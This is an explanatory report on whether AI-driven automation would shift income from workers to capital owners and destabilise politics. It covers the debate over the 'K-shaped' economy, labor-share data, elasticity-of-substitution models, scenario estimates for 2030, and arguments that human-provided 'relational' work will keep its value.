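# Work, dignity and ownership: would automation-driven inequality be politically unstable?

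## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Most adults rely on paid work for their income and for much of their social standing. People have long worried that automation, the use of machines for tasks that people used to do, could reduce both at once, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have increased that worry. Some economists expect machines to lower the value of human work while enriching the people who own the machines. The economy would then split into a group getting richer and a group getting poorer, which might make politics unstable. Others think that wages will survive, that income should never have depended on jobs, that governments should defend work itself, or that the real danger is a quiet loss of power without an uprising.

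### Labor income and capital income

National income is what a country's residents earn from producing goods and services. Economists divide it into the labor share, which pays for work through wages, salaries and benefits such as health insurance, and the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. Capital means everything productive besides labor. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber shop. In rich countries, the capital share has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

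Economists once thought labor's share of income hardly moved. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that its stability was among the most surprising facts in economic statistics, and others named the pattern Bowley's Law, after an economist who had compiled the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* reports that the American share fell in the late 20th century, and faster after 2000. It reached a new low in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), though economists disagree about how much of the fall is real.

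Part of that disagreement comes from mistakenly treating everything that isn't pay as income for owners. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York used the national accounts to break down a dollar of US income in the second quarter of 2026. Workers received 50.4 cents in pay and benefits. Owners received nearly 17 cents in after-tax corporate profit, interest and rent, though 3.6 of those cents were only an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Sole proprietors and partners in businesses earned 6.7 cents. Nearly 17 cents went to depreciation, the replacement of worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and governments collected 9.8 cents in taxes on production, imports and corporate profits. After subtracting depreciation and those taxes, labor's share of the remainder is 68.3 percent. That net figure is probably the better guide to what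 people have to live on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics prefers the gross figure for checking whether pay keeps up with productivity.

The self-employed are hard to handle in any measure that divides income between labor and capital. Suppose a plumber who owns her van and tools clears $100,000 in a year of 2,000 hours. Some of that is pay for her work and some is a return on the van and tools, but nobody records the split. The Bureau assumes that she earns the same per hour as the average employee. If that average is $40, her labor income is $80,000 and her capital income is $20,000. If it is $55, her labor income is $110,000 and her implied capital income is minus $10,000. The same thing happened in the official national series, where the estimated pay of proprietors exceeded their total income for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987.

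Households, unlike nations, mostly live on income from work. *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) reports that labor provides most of the average household's income in every fifth of the distribution, counting income before taxes and before benefits for people on low incomes. Capital income matters much more within the top 1 percent. Most households have too little wealth to live on capital income. At a return of 4 percent, a household would need $1.25 million in assets to receive $50,000 a year, and by Trammell's figures about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth at all. The poorest fifth already depend heavily on public benefits. In 2022, public health insurance for low-income adults and children was worth 48 percent as much to them as their income before such benefits.

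### Where "K-shaped" came from

In 2020 economists debated which letter the recovery from the pandemic recession would resemble. A V meant a steep fall and a quick rebound, a U a slower rebound, and an L a fall followed by stagnation. An anonymous Twitter user called "Ivan the K" suggested a K, and Peter Atwater, who teaches economics at William & Mary, popularized the label in a series of articles, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Economist behind K-shaped economy sees a 'sea of despair'*. The K described a split in which white-collar employees kept their jobs and worked from home while share prices rose, and layoffs at factories, restaurants and entertainment venues pushed unemployment to nearly 15 percent. The label faded when employers, short of staff after the reopening, gave their lowest-paid workers the largest raises. It came back in 2025 as hiring slowed, according to Rugaber (2025),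 in *The K-shaped economy means inflation hurts at the bottom*.

By then people were using it for at least three different splits.

- **Rich and poor consumers.** Well-off households see their incomes and assets grow and keep spending, while poorer ones struggle with prices. Companies plan around this: Rugaber reports that Coca-Cola was pushing premium drinks and mini cans at the same time.
- **Booming and lagging industries.** Construction of AI data centers soars while factories lay people off. In the stock market, analysts raise their earnings forecasts for seven giant technology firms and cut them for the other companies in the S&P 500 index.
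- **Owners and workers.** The income of companies and their shareholders pulls away from pay. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) has this sense in its title, and the investment firm PIMCO, in *Why US productivity gains no longer reach workers*, put large firms that are deploying AI on one arm of the K and workers on the other.

These splits overlap but don't always match. A surgeon with a high salary and no savings is on the upper arm among consumers but on the lower arm among owners and workers. Statisticians count both a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage as labor income, so the gap between the two can widen for years without changing the labor share. The argument about automation concerns the split between owners and workers, so evidence about consumers, such as who buys first-class plane tickets, bears on it only indirectly.

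Several economists complain that the term "K-shaped" has lost its meaning. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, in NPR's *Has the economy gone C-shaped?*, recalls that it originally meant the poor getting poorer while the rich got richer. People now use it for inequality in general, he says, and inequality can grow while everyone gains. Patterson and Mallaby, in *K-Shaped Everything + Affordability Crisis + Trump vs. Mamdani Populism*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly object that a K requires a growing gap, not just a large one. They add that whether the gap is growing depends on the years chosen and on whether one measures income, wealth or spending. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he is sick of the K and proposed a C instead, for an economy whose two ends are converging. Axios' *Economists are questioning the K-shaped narrative* (2026)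 also reports that some economists think the story goes further than the data support.

Strain's point matters because a lower arm that falls could have quite different political effects from one that rises more slowly than the upper arm. A workable definition has to say which group is on each arm and what is being measured. This report uses "K-shaped economy" to mean one in which one group's fortunes rise while another's fall or stagnate.

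### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Automation moves income from labor to capital.
2. A small part of the population owns most of the capital.
3. Most people's income depends on work.
4. Much of their social standing depends on work too.
5. People who lose both at once will produce unrest or political upheaval.

The premise about automation does not require mass unemployment, which Krugman (2026) thinks unlikely in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*. He argues that data centers absorb enormous sums but employ very few people, so investing in them instead of in factories or offices lowers the demand for labor, and wages grow more slowly or conceivably fall. Trammell considers a more radical case, full automation, in which machines can do all the work that production needs at lower cost than people. Nearly all income would then go to owners. Trammell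 also allows that labor's share of income could rise if some important goods still need human hands. Whether it rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor in production.

Wages can also rise while the labor share falls. Suppose output doubles from 100 units to 200 while the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group then receive 90 units instead of 60, which is 50 percent more, and owners receive 110 instead of 40. It is far from obvious whether workers in that position would revolt, and the first premise alone cannot settle the question.

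How a shift of income from labor to capital affects inequality between people depends on who owns the capital. If everyone owned an equal share of the nation's capital, a lower labor share would change the source of people's income more than its distribution. But ownership in the United States is highly concentrated. The bottom half of Americans by wealth held 1.1 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, a Federal Reserve data series, and Rugaber puts the holdings of the richest tenth at roughly 87 percent of the stock market. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, in Trammell's figures. A rough calculation shows how the effects of automation and concentrated ownership compound.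 If a tenth of the population owns nine tenths of the capital and everyone earns the same from work, that tenth receives 34 percent of all income when the capital share is 30 percent, and 58 percent when it is 60 percent.

Krugman warns against treating workers and owners as two uniform classes in conflict. Owners differ among themselves even more than workers do, and he thinks this makes things worse, because a disproportionate share of the gains goes to a very small group that also uses its money to buy political influence.

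The premise about standing is harder to measure, and the writers who press it mostly argue from values. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, a former White House adviser, distinguishes job disruption from the larger marginalization of human beings in the workforce, and wants dignity at the center of the response. His earlier essay *Economic Dignity*, also in Democracy, suggests how work confers standing. Its first pillar is the capacity to care for one's family, which Sperling promises to "those who do their part". On that view, the money matters partly because the person has contributed something for it. Covit, in *Work in the Age of AI*, connects standing to politics, arguing that an economy that produces abundance but strips citizens of purpose and dignity undermines democratic life.

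Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, give the fullest account among these works of how loss could lead to upheaval. They argue that high inequality gives elites more influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. This weakens democracies, which then become less able to restrain inequality, and a sudden displacement of workers could speed up the cycle. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, raises the same worry more cautiously. It also notes that many people fear for their jobs but a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, which complicates predictions of revolt.

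Bell and Korinek propose a mechanism in which inequality causes political instability. If this mechanism works, it would work even among people whose self-respect was intact. The claim that losing income and standing *together* makes a society explosive is an additional one and needs its own evidence.

### Income and standing as separate ties

The third and fourth premises describe two separate ties, one between work and income and one between work and respect, though people often speak of "losing work" as one event. Existing institutions already loosen these ties one at a time. A retired teacher has an income without a job, and few people think less of her for it. A man who cares full time for a disabled parent may have his neighbors' respect but no wage. Someone in a badly paid job may not earn enough to live on.

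Policies also differ in which ties they affect. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test, would loosen the link between jobs and income. It would not directly help a bookkeeper who misses being needed. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and shrinks as earnings rise, also protects income, and people can receive it while keeping a job and whatever standing the job brings. Ownership dividends would pay people as owners, directly or through a public fund, and supporters can hope that a shareholder's check carries less stigma than a welfare check. Work requirements strengthen the link between jobs and income by making even public support depend on having a job. Bell and Korinek advise against them for that reason if the labor market itself breaks down.

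A government can make people's income less dependent on work more easily than their esteem, because it can legislate payments but not esteem. Payments could remove most of the danger of revolt if its cause is lost income, but people angry about lost standing might stay furious even if a generous payment kept them comfortable.

### What "unstable" can mean

Predictions of instability cover at least three outcomes, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

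"Violence and unrest" means riots, sabotage, political killings or insurrection. Atwater has something like this in mind when he tells Rogelberg that people who believe they can never win may still try to make others lose. He cites a 2011 study that linked the Arab Spring uprisings to rising food prices. That is a precedent for hardship leading to revolt, but the hardship was expensive food, and neither automation nor job loss had much to do with it.

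Electoral upheaval means voters abandoning established parties or bringing to power people who promise to break with the existing order. The term needs a threshold that excludes ordinary election losses. Rugaber notes that anger over rents and groceries helped Democrats win several prominent American elections in November 2025. Democracy is working normally when a governing party loses votes over the cost of living.

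A change of regime is a change in the system of government itself, such as when a democracy becomes an oligarchy, the rule of a few very rich people. It can happen without violence and while elections are still held. Bell and Korinek describe the possible end point as a new equilibrium with wide income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens. Such an order might last for decades without open revolt. So someone can believe that automation will end democracy and that no unrest will follow, and a decade without riots would not prove that person wrong.

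### The rival views

Each of the main alternatives breaks the chain at a different point.

- Those who expect people to go on earning from work reject premise 1, because they think buyers will keep paying for things that only humans can provide, or that they value partly because a human provides them.
- Those who blame the tie between jobs and income can accept the forecast about machines, but they reject premises 3 and 4 as permanent facts and treat them as arrangements that a society could change.
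- Those who would protect work itself hold firmly to premise 4 and reject premise 1 as destiny, since laws, taxes and bargaining can steer technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them.
- Those who see the real loss as political power reject premise 5, on the grounds that people whose labor nobody needs have little left to withhold, and may lose their influence without any upheaval at all.

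## The case that automation will separate owners from workers

The most complete case for a split between owners and workers is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell published in December 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell, an economist at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, also explains the argument in a Forethought interview, *Will automation cause runaway inequality*. The essay responds to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, so without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until something like a major war breaks up the fortunes. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because they expect machines to be able to produce things without human workers.

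### Why more capital has usually helped workers

Each extra piece of capital is less useful than the last. A third hammer does little for someone with two hands. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a small group that owns every oasis in a desert. Any one of them can get richer by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the desert turns into a swamp and water becomes nearly worthless. The owners then earn less than they did at the start, while everybody else gets cheap water. In the same way, when rich people accumulate machines, they push down the return on machines and push up the wages of the people who operate them.

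How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to equipment costs and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the elasticity is 2. Economists often assume that it stays the same however much capital there is, which gives this production function:

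Y = [a·K^p + (1 − a)·L^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and σ is the elasticity. If K and L both start at 1, then a is the capital share at the start. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = K^a·L^(1−a). When capital and labor each earn what their last unit adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labor income is a/(1 − a) times (K/L)^p. If σ is above 1, p is positive and more capital per worker raises the capital share, so capital and labor are called gross substitutes. If σ is below 1, p is negative and more capital per worker lowers the capital share, so the two are called gross complements.

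Suppose the capital share is 40 percent and capital per worker rises tenfold. The ratio of capital income to labor income starts at 40 to 60, or 0.67. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, p is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.067. If the elasticity is 2, p is one half and the ratio rises to 2.1.

| Elasticity | Capital share | Output | Wage | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
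| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, owners have ten times the capital but earn about a quarter of their earlier income. At 2, their income grows almost sixfold. The wage rises at every elasticity in the table, and at 2 it nearly doubles even though labor's share of income falls from 60 to 32 percent.

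Most estimates put the elasticity well below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust, at least for the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which would be an odd choice if machines could already stand in for people. With 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, for example, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Piketty's evidence on the other side was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-20th century than before or since, and the capital share fell, whereas an elasticity below 1 implies it should have risen. Trammell and Patel think this has other explanations, such as the heavy regulation of capital at the time. A single episode in two countries also seems like weak evidence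 compared with the rest.

### How automation can cut wages

Giving people more of the same machines raises wages at any elasticity, but automation can lower wages because it lets machines do tasks that only people could do before. The economist David Ricardo dismissed fears about machinery in Parliament in 1819, but by 1821 he had decided that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to them. Krugman (2026) recounts this change of mind in *Technology, Capital and Skills* and adds that economists still argue about whether Ricardo was right about the Britain of his day.

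Automation can lower workers' pay even when it raises output. In a hypothetical economy with 100 tasks, buyers spend the same amount on each task. Machines do 40 of the tasks and people do 60. There are as many machines as workers, and each machine is as productive as a worker. If ten more tasks are automated, workers' share of income drops from 60 to 50 percent, but output rises by only 2 percent because the same number of machines must cover more tasks. Workers then get half of 102 instead of 60 percent of 100, so their pay falls by 15 percent.

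If the economy had ten machines for every worker, the same invention would raise output by 28 percent and wages by 7 percent. So automation is most likely to hurt workers when it saves firms little and machines are scarce.

### How far labor's share could fall

Full automation takes this process to its limit. Trammell and Patel count automation as full when every job has a machine-made alternative that buyers accept as a fairly close substitute, even if not every job disappears. People who expect human services to keep their value dispute that buyers will accept such substitutes for every job. Once labor is no longer a bottleneck, robots stay useful however many there are, and the share of income that goes to their owners rises toward 100 percent. Trammell later added a note that wages might even be very high in such a world, though they would be a tiny share of all income.

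Albrecht replies that a rising capital share is very different from one that reaches 100 percent. For labor's share to vanish, either machines have to be perfect substitutes for people, so that nobody has a comparative advantage in anything, or capital has to outgrow labor forever. For capital to keep growing like that, its return would have to stay above depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers want in return for waiting, no matter how much capital already existed. Albrecht thinks AI itself makes this harder, because fast progress raises depreciation by making equipment obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips depreciate by 30 percent a year.

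Some arithmetic supports him. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that capital in the United States earns 11.5 percent a year before depreciation of 5 percent. With an elasticity of 2 and a starting capital share of 40 percent, the return before depreciation falls toward 4.6 percent as capital accumulates. Investors would stop adding capital well before the return fell that low, because it would not cover depreciation. If they require 4 percent after depreciation, they stop when capital per worker is about two and a half times its present level and the capital share is 51 percent.

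This calculation holds technology fixed, but Trammell and Patel expect technology to keep improving. Robots that build robots would make capital cheaper and more productive, and accumulation could start again after each advance. The exact endpoint may not matter much for politics. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the population owns nine tenths of the capital, a capital share of 70 percent would already give that tenth about two thirds of all income.

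### Why ownership would stay concentrated

A high capital share would be much less divisive if most people owned a decent amount of capital, but Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated. If everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100 percent would raise the American Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75, which is the Gini coefficient for wealth. But poorer households tend to own assets that would be of little use in an automated economy. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, usually their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help make robots or computer chips, and its value comes mostly from an aging building or from being near other people. For the price of the median American house, someone could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

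Companies are the assets that should gain most, and few people own much of them. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of public stock, and that the Gini coefficient for stock ownership is at least roughly 0.9. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock at all. As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95 after full automation. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Some of their inputs are shaky. Their essay originally gave a wealth Gini of 0.83, which Trammell lowered after the bank report he had relied on disappeared from the web.

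Inequality would settle at that level only if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. Trammell and Patel think the rich would continue to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Small differences compound over a lifetime. Over 50 years, $1 million grows to $29.5 million at 7 percent and $11.5 million at 5 percent. In an economy that needs workers, big savers eventually lower their own returns and raise wages. With full automation, that correction disappears and the gap keeps widening.

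Part of the difference in returns comes from private markets. Much of the economy's growth happens in young companies that expand quickly, usually before they sell shares to the public, so founders, early employees and large private investors get most of the gains. By Trammell and Patel's figures, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. They attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology, which small investors can't inspect and so won't pay full price for. Their example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the sultan of Oman could invest in but an ordinary American's retirement account could not.

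Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the stock market in 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of a leading AI developer, so the strongest version of the claim, that the public will remain unable to invest, looks too pessimistic for now. The timing still fits the essay's account, because growth before a listing goes mostly to insiders and private investors. Ordinary shareholders can get some of this growth indirectly, since public companies may own stakes in private ones. A listing also does little by itself to spread ownership. The poorer half of American households own about 1 percent of public stock, and if they buy newly listed shares in the same proportion, they will own about 1 percent of those too.

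Trammell and Patel expect companies to stop going public only once inequality is so extreme that the savings of everyone but the rich are too small to be worth raising, which is clearly some way off. They also note that the developers of a new technology rarely keep most of the gains. Most of the growth that railroads made possible, for example, went to people who bought and sold goods rather than to railroad owners. So even wide ownership of the AI companies might give people only a modest part of what AI produces.

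Inheritance would matter more too. Today people without rich parents can build wealth by saving part of their wages. If wages became a negligible part of income, a child's place in the wealth distribution would depend almost entirely on how much the parents had and how much of it they passed on. Heirs have often spent their family's fortune. In an automated economy the family could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. Entrepreneurs now change the ranking of the rich by making new fortunes, but this would also stop once machines that somebody already owned did the entrepreneurs' work.

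The same thing could happen between countries. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of underused labor and could import equipment and know-how to make it productive. If labor no longer matters, they lose that advantage. Most could not rely on natural resources instead, since these account for only about 5 percent of global income.

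The spiral is the most speculative part of the case. It assumes decades or centuries of secure property rights and no serious redistribution, although Trammell and Patel themselves want a progressive tax on capital. AI could also narrow the gap in returns by giving small savers cheap, excellent advice or by making it easier to pool their money. Trammell and Patel concede this but doubt it would close the gap completely. They describe how wealth would concentrate in the long run if nobody stopped it. Capital's share of income could become high long before the dynasties form.

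### What might happen by 2030

Korinek and colleagues look at a much shorter period in a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which examines how AI could affect American incomes by 2030. Anthropic has an interest in the subject. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and other outside economists commented on a draft, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, though the company did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

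The model treats the economy as a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each time a task comes up, the cheaper of a person or a machine does it. A scenario sets how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it saves, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks appear for people. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks in 2030 and people use it for those tasks 40 percent of the time, so it is used in 12 percent of the work.

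AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. People who lose those jobs have to search for others, often in an unfamiliar line of work, and unemployment rises while they look. The two-way split is crude because it puts nurses in the exposed group, while Anthropic's summary mentions nursing as a less exposed job that displaced programmers might move into.

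Korinek and colleagues get the following results for 2030. Wages and incomes are relative to an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
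| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labor income | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners collect nearly all the extra output. Even in the substantial scenario, about four points of national income shift from labor to capital in four years, almost as much as the American labor share fell in the four decades after 1980.

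The elasticity of substitution between tasks in this model is 0.5, so tasks are gross complements. Under that assumption, accumulating capital would by itself raise labor's share, but labor's share falls in all three scenarios because of automation. As in the invented economy of 100 tasks, when a machine takes over a task, the task's entire wage bill goes to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. The low historical estimates of the elasticity are a good argument against Piketty's account of the past, but they don't rule out automation lowering labor's share.

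In the model, automation also divides workers from one another. In the extreme scenario, pay in jobs such as construction and cleaning rises by a third because those workers become scarce relative to everything else. Office workers and professionals lose income, and 18 percent of them are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could restore their income with payments worth 9 percent of GDP, about what Social Security and Medicare cost together, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. The workers who lose income would therefore mostly be better educated than people usually assume.

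These wage results depend heavily on how fast the economy can add capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by 9.7 percent. It rises by 30 percent if investors will supply any amount of capital at the current return, and falls by 9 percent if they respond sluggishly. The results also depend on how readily the model lets pay adjust. If pay in cognitive jobs adjusts immediately, it falls by 42 percent and almost no cognitive workers are unemployed for long. If it barely adjusts, it ends up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

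A mediocre technology could be harder on workers than a brilliant one. Korinek and colleagues model a case in which AI spreads and saves money only as much as in the substantial scenario, but it nearly always replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them and arrives when capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7 percent, but total labor income falls, and restoring the income of cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the economy's gains. Technology of this kind, which Acemoglu and his coauthor Pascual Restrepo call "so-so", would leave very little to redistribute.

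Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the extreme one isn't a forecast. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expect, and the typical answers, fed into the model, produce something close to the substantial scenario. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities and use are growing.

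The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, political responses and catastrophic risks. It also leaves out robots that could take over physical work, which is a large part of why manual workers do so well in it. In the model, a laid-off programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but people who change occupations often take a large pay cut. Anthropic also reports that some reviewers doubted whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

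Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, builds a model in which households differ in wealth and skill and receive only part of the profits from automation. If automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes old equipment obsolete and sends most of its profits to a few owners, the model economy ends up with less consumption and less capital than it would have without automation. With wider ownership, bigger productivity gains and less obsolescence, it ends up with more of both. Bayraktar assumed several of the key numbers and describes the bad case as a stress test. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between these two outcomes.

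### What data centers do to wages

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) expects labor's share of income to fall even if AI doesn't replace anybody, because the money spent on data centers would have employed more people in other industries. He cites estimates that a typical campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The American economy has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so $8 billion invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the big technology companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries. His estimate is lower than the 14 million jobs that result from dividing $10 trillion by $700,000.

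Krugman expects the ten million people to still have jobs, but with less capital to work with, and their bargaining position and pay would suffer. This is the hammer example in reverse. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5 and capital's share of income is 40 percent, taking away a tenth of each worker's capital lowers the wage by about 8 percent. At an elasticity of 2, the wage falls by only about 2 percent. Krugman's argument is therefore strongest if capital and labor are complements in the rest of the economy, while Trammell and Patel's requires them to become substitutes, so both could be right about different decades.

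The argument also depends on AI spending reducing other investment. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, shows that business investment in computing and software has risen as a share of GDP since early 2023 while all other investment has fallen. He attributes the fall mainly to the AI boom driving up interest rates. High rates discourage people from building houses and factories, but they matter less for chips that will be obsolete in a few years. Other investment also rose during the 1990s technology boom, largely because so much money came in from abroad. If foreign savers financed this boom too, much of the problem would go away. A few years of one kind of investment rising while the rest falls is fairly weak evidence that the rise caused the fall.

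The $700,000 average probably exaggerates the lost jobs as well. Krugman says that housing construction is among the sectors that AI has squeezed hardest, and money spent on houses would not have equipped many workers, because a finished house employs almost nobody.

Krugman's views on AI and wages have shifted a good deal. In June 2026 he was less pessimistic than he had been a few months earlier, but by October he was much more pessimistic, because the spending had turned out so large and the jobs so few. His views on ownership have been steadier. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that AI will do more harm because it has arrived in a country where wealth and political influence are already so unequal.

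## The case that people will go on earning from work

Machines have taken over most of the work that people did in 1821, when David Ricardo worried that they would leave workers without jobs. Yet Americans of prime working age are now more likely to have a job than at almost any time on record. Alex Imas, an economist who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, made this point to Patel and Trammell on Patel's podcast in 2026.

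In his view, Ricardo overlooked what people do with the money they save when machines make things cheaper. Suppose a household spends $50 of every $100 on goods and $50 on services, and machines halve the price of goods. If the household then buys 20 percent more goods, it spends $30 on them and has $70 left for services, so demand for service workers rises. American farming, the standard example, employed about 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, although people eat more than they did then.

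Trammell objects that nothing has ever been completely automated. A factory with hardly any workers still uses machines that people built from materials that people mined. If you count all the labor along the supply chain, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is only about 50 percent. The past two centuries are good evidence about partial automation but provide little evidence about an economy whose supply chains run without people.

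### New tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that work has survived because technology has two opposing effects. It displaces people from some tasks, but it also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, at least at first. Imas notes that six in ten jobs people hold today didn't exist in 1940.

In the imaginary economy of 100 equally valuable tasks, automating ten of them cut labor's share of income from 60 to 50 percent. Ten new tasks for people would bring that share back to 60 percent if they replaced ten old tasks that machines did. If the new tasks were added to the existing 100 instead, it would take 25 of them to bring the share back to 60 percent.

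All this assumes that people have an advantage in the new tasks. They usually have had one, because earlier machines were specialized and a loom couldn't learn bookkeeping. An AI system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do would undermine that assumption. People would then need jobs for which being human is the qualification.

### The relational sector

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that there will be plenty of such work in what he calls the relational sector, which covers goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them. The sector includes more than the arts. Software might do a doctor's paperwork, call the pharmacy and work out the diagnosis, but Imas still counts the doctor's job as relational if patients will pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

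Imas's argument starts with AI making ordinary products cheap, which leaves people with more to spend. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward things with a high income elasticity, meaning that spending on them rises faster than income. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If relational goods have a high income elasticity, a growing share of spending will go to them. They will also become more expensive relative to everything else, since a therapist can't see ten times as many patients an hour. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually see it as a problem, but here it would keep people employed.

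The least obvious step is why richer people would want human services in particular. Imas thinks that people desire things partly because others want them and can't have them, and that this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested the idea by barring some people, chosen at random, from acquiring a product. Those who could still buy it offered more, roughly twice as much by Imas's account, even though the product was identical and the buyers were anonymous.

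Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid real money for art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI was involved, and they varied the number of copies. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but 21 percent to an AI-made one. Bidders seemed to feel that anything made with AI could always be reproduced. On the podcast, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference to the AI version, a stronger claim than his own figures support.

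The print experiment supports the claim about exclusivity, but I doubt exclusivity explains much of the demand for nurses or childcare workers. Patients don't value a nurse any more because other patients can't have one. They may well value a nurse's company or judgment, but that is a different preference and needs separate evidence.

There is a good deal of evidence that people value creative work less when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which the same paintings got lower ratings for beauty, profundity and worth when researchers labeled them as AI-made. Similar effects appear for music and news headlines, even among people who say they can't tell the works apart, so the preference depends on buyers knowing who made what. In research described by Columbia Business School, people valued human art more when they compared it directly with work labeled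 as AI-made, so artists might protect their prices by making the distinction clear.

Imas also points to what people already buy. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks tried running its stores with fewer workers and more automation, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. That number indicates how large the relational sector might be, but it doesn't measure how much people value having a human do the work, because machines can't yet do most of these jobs.

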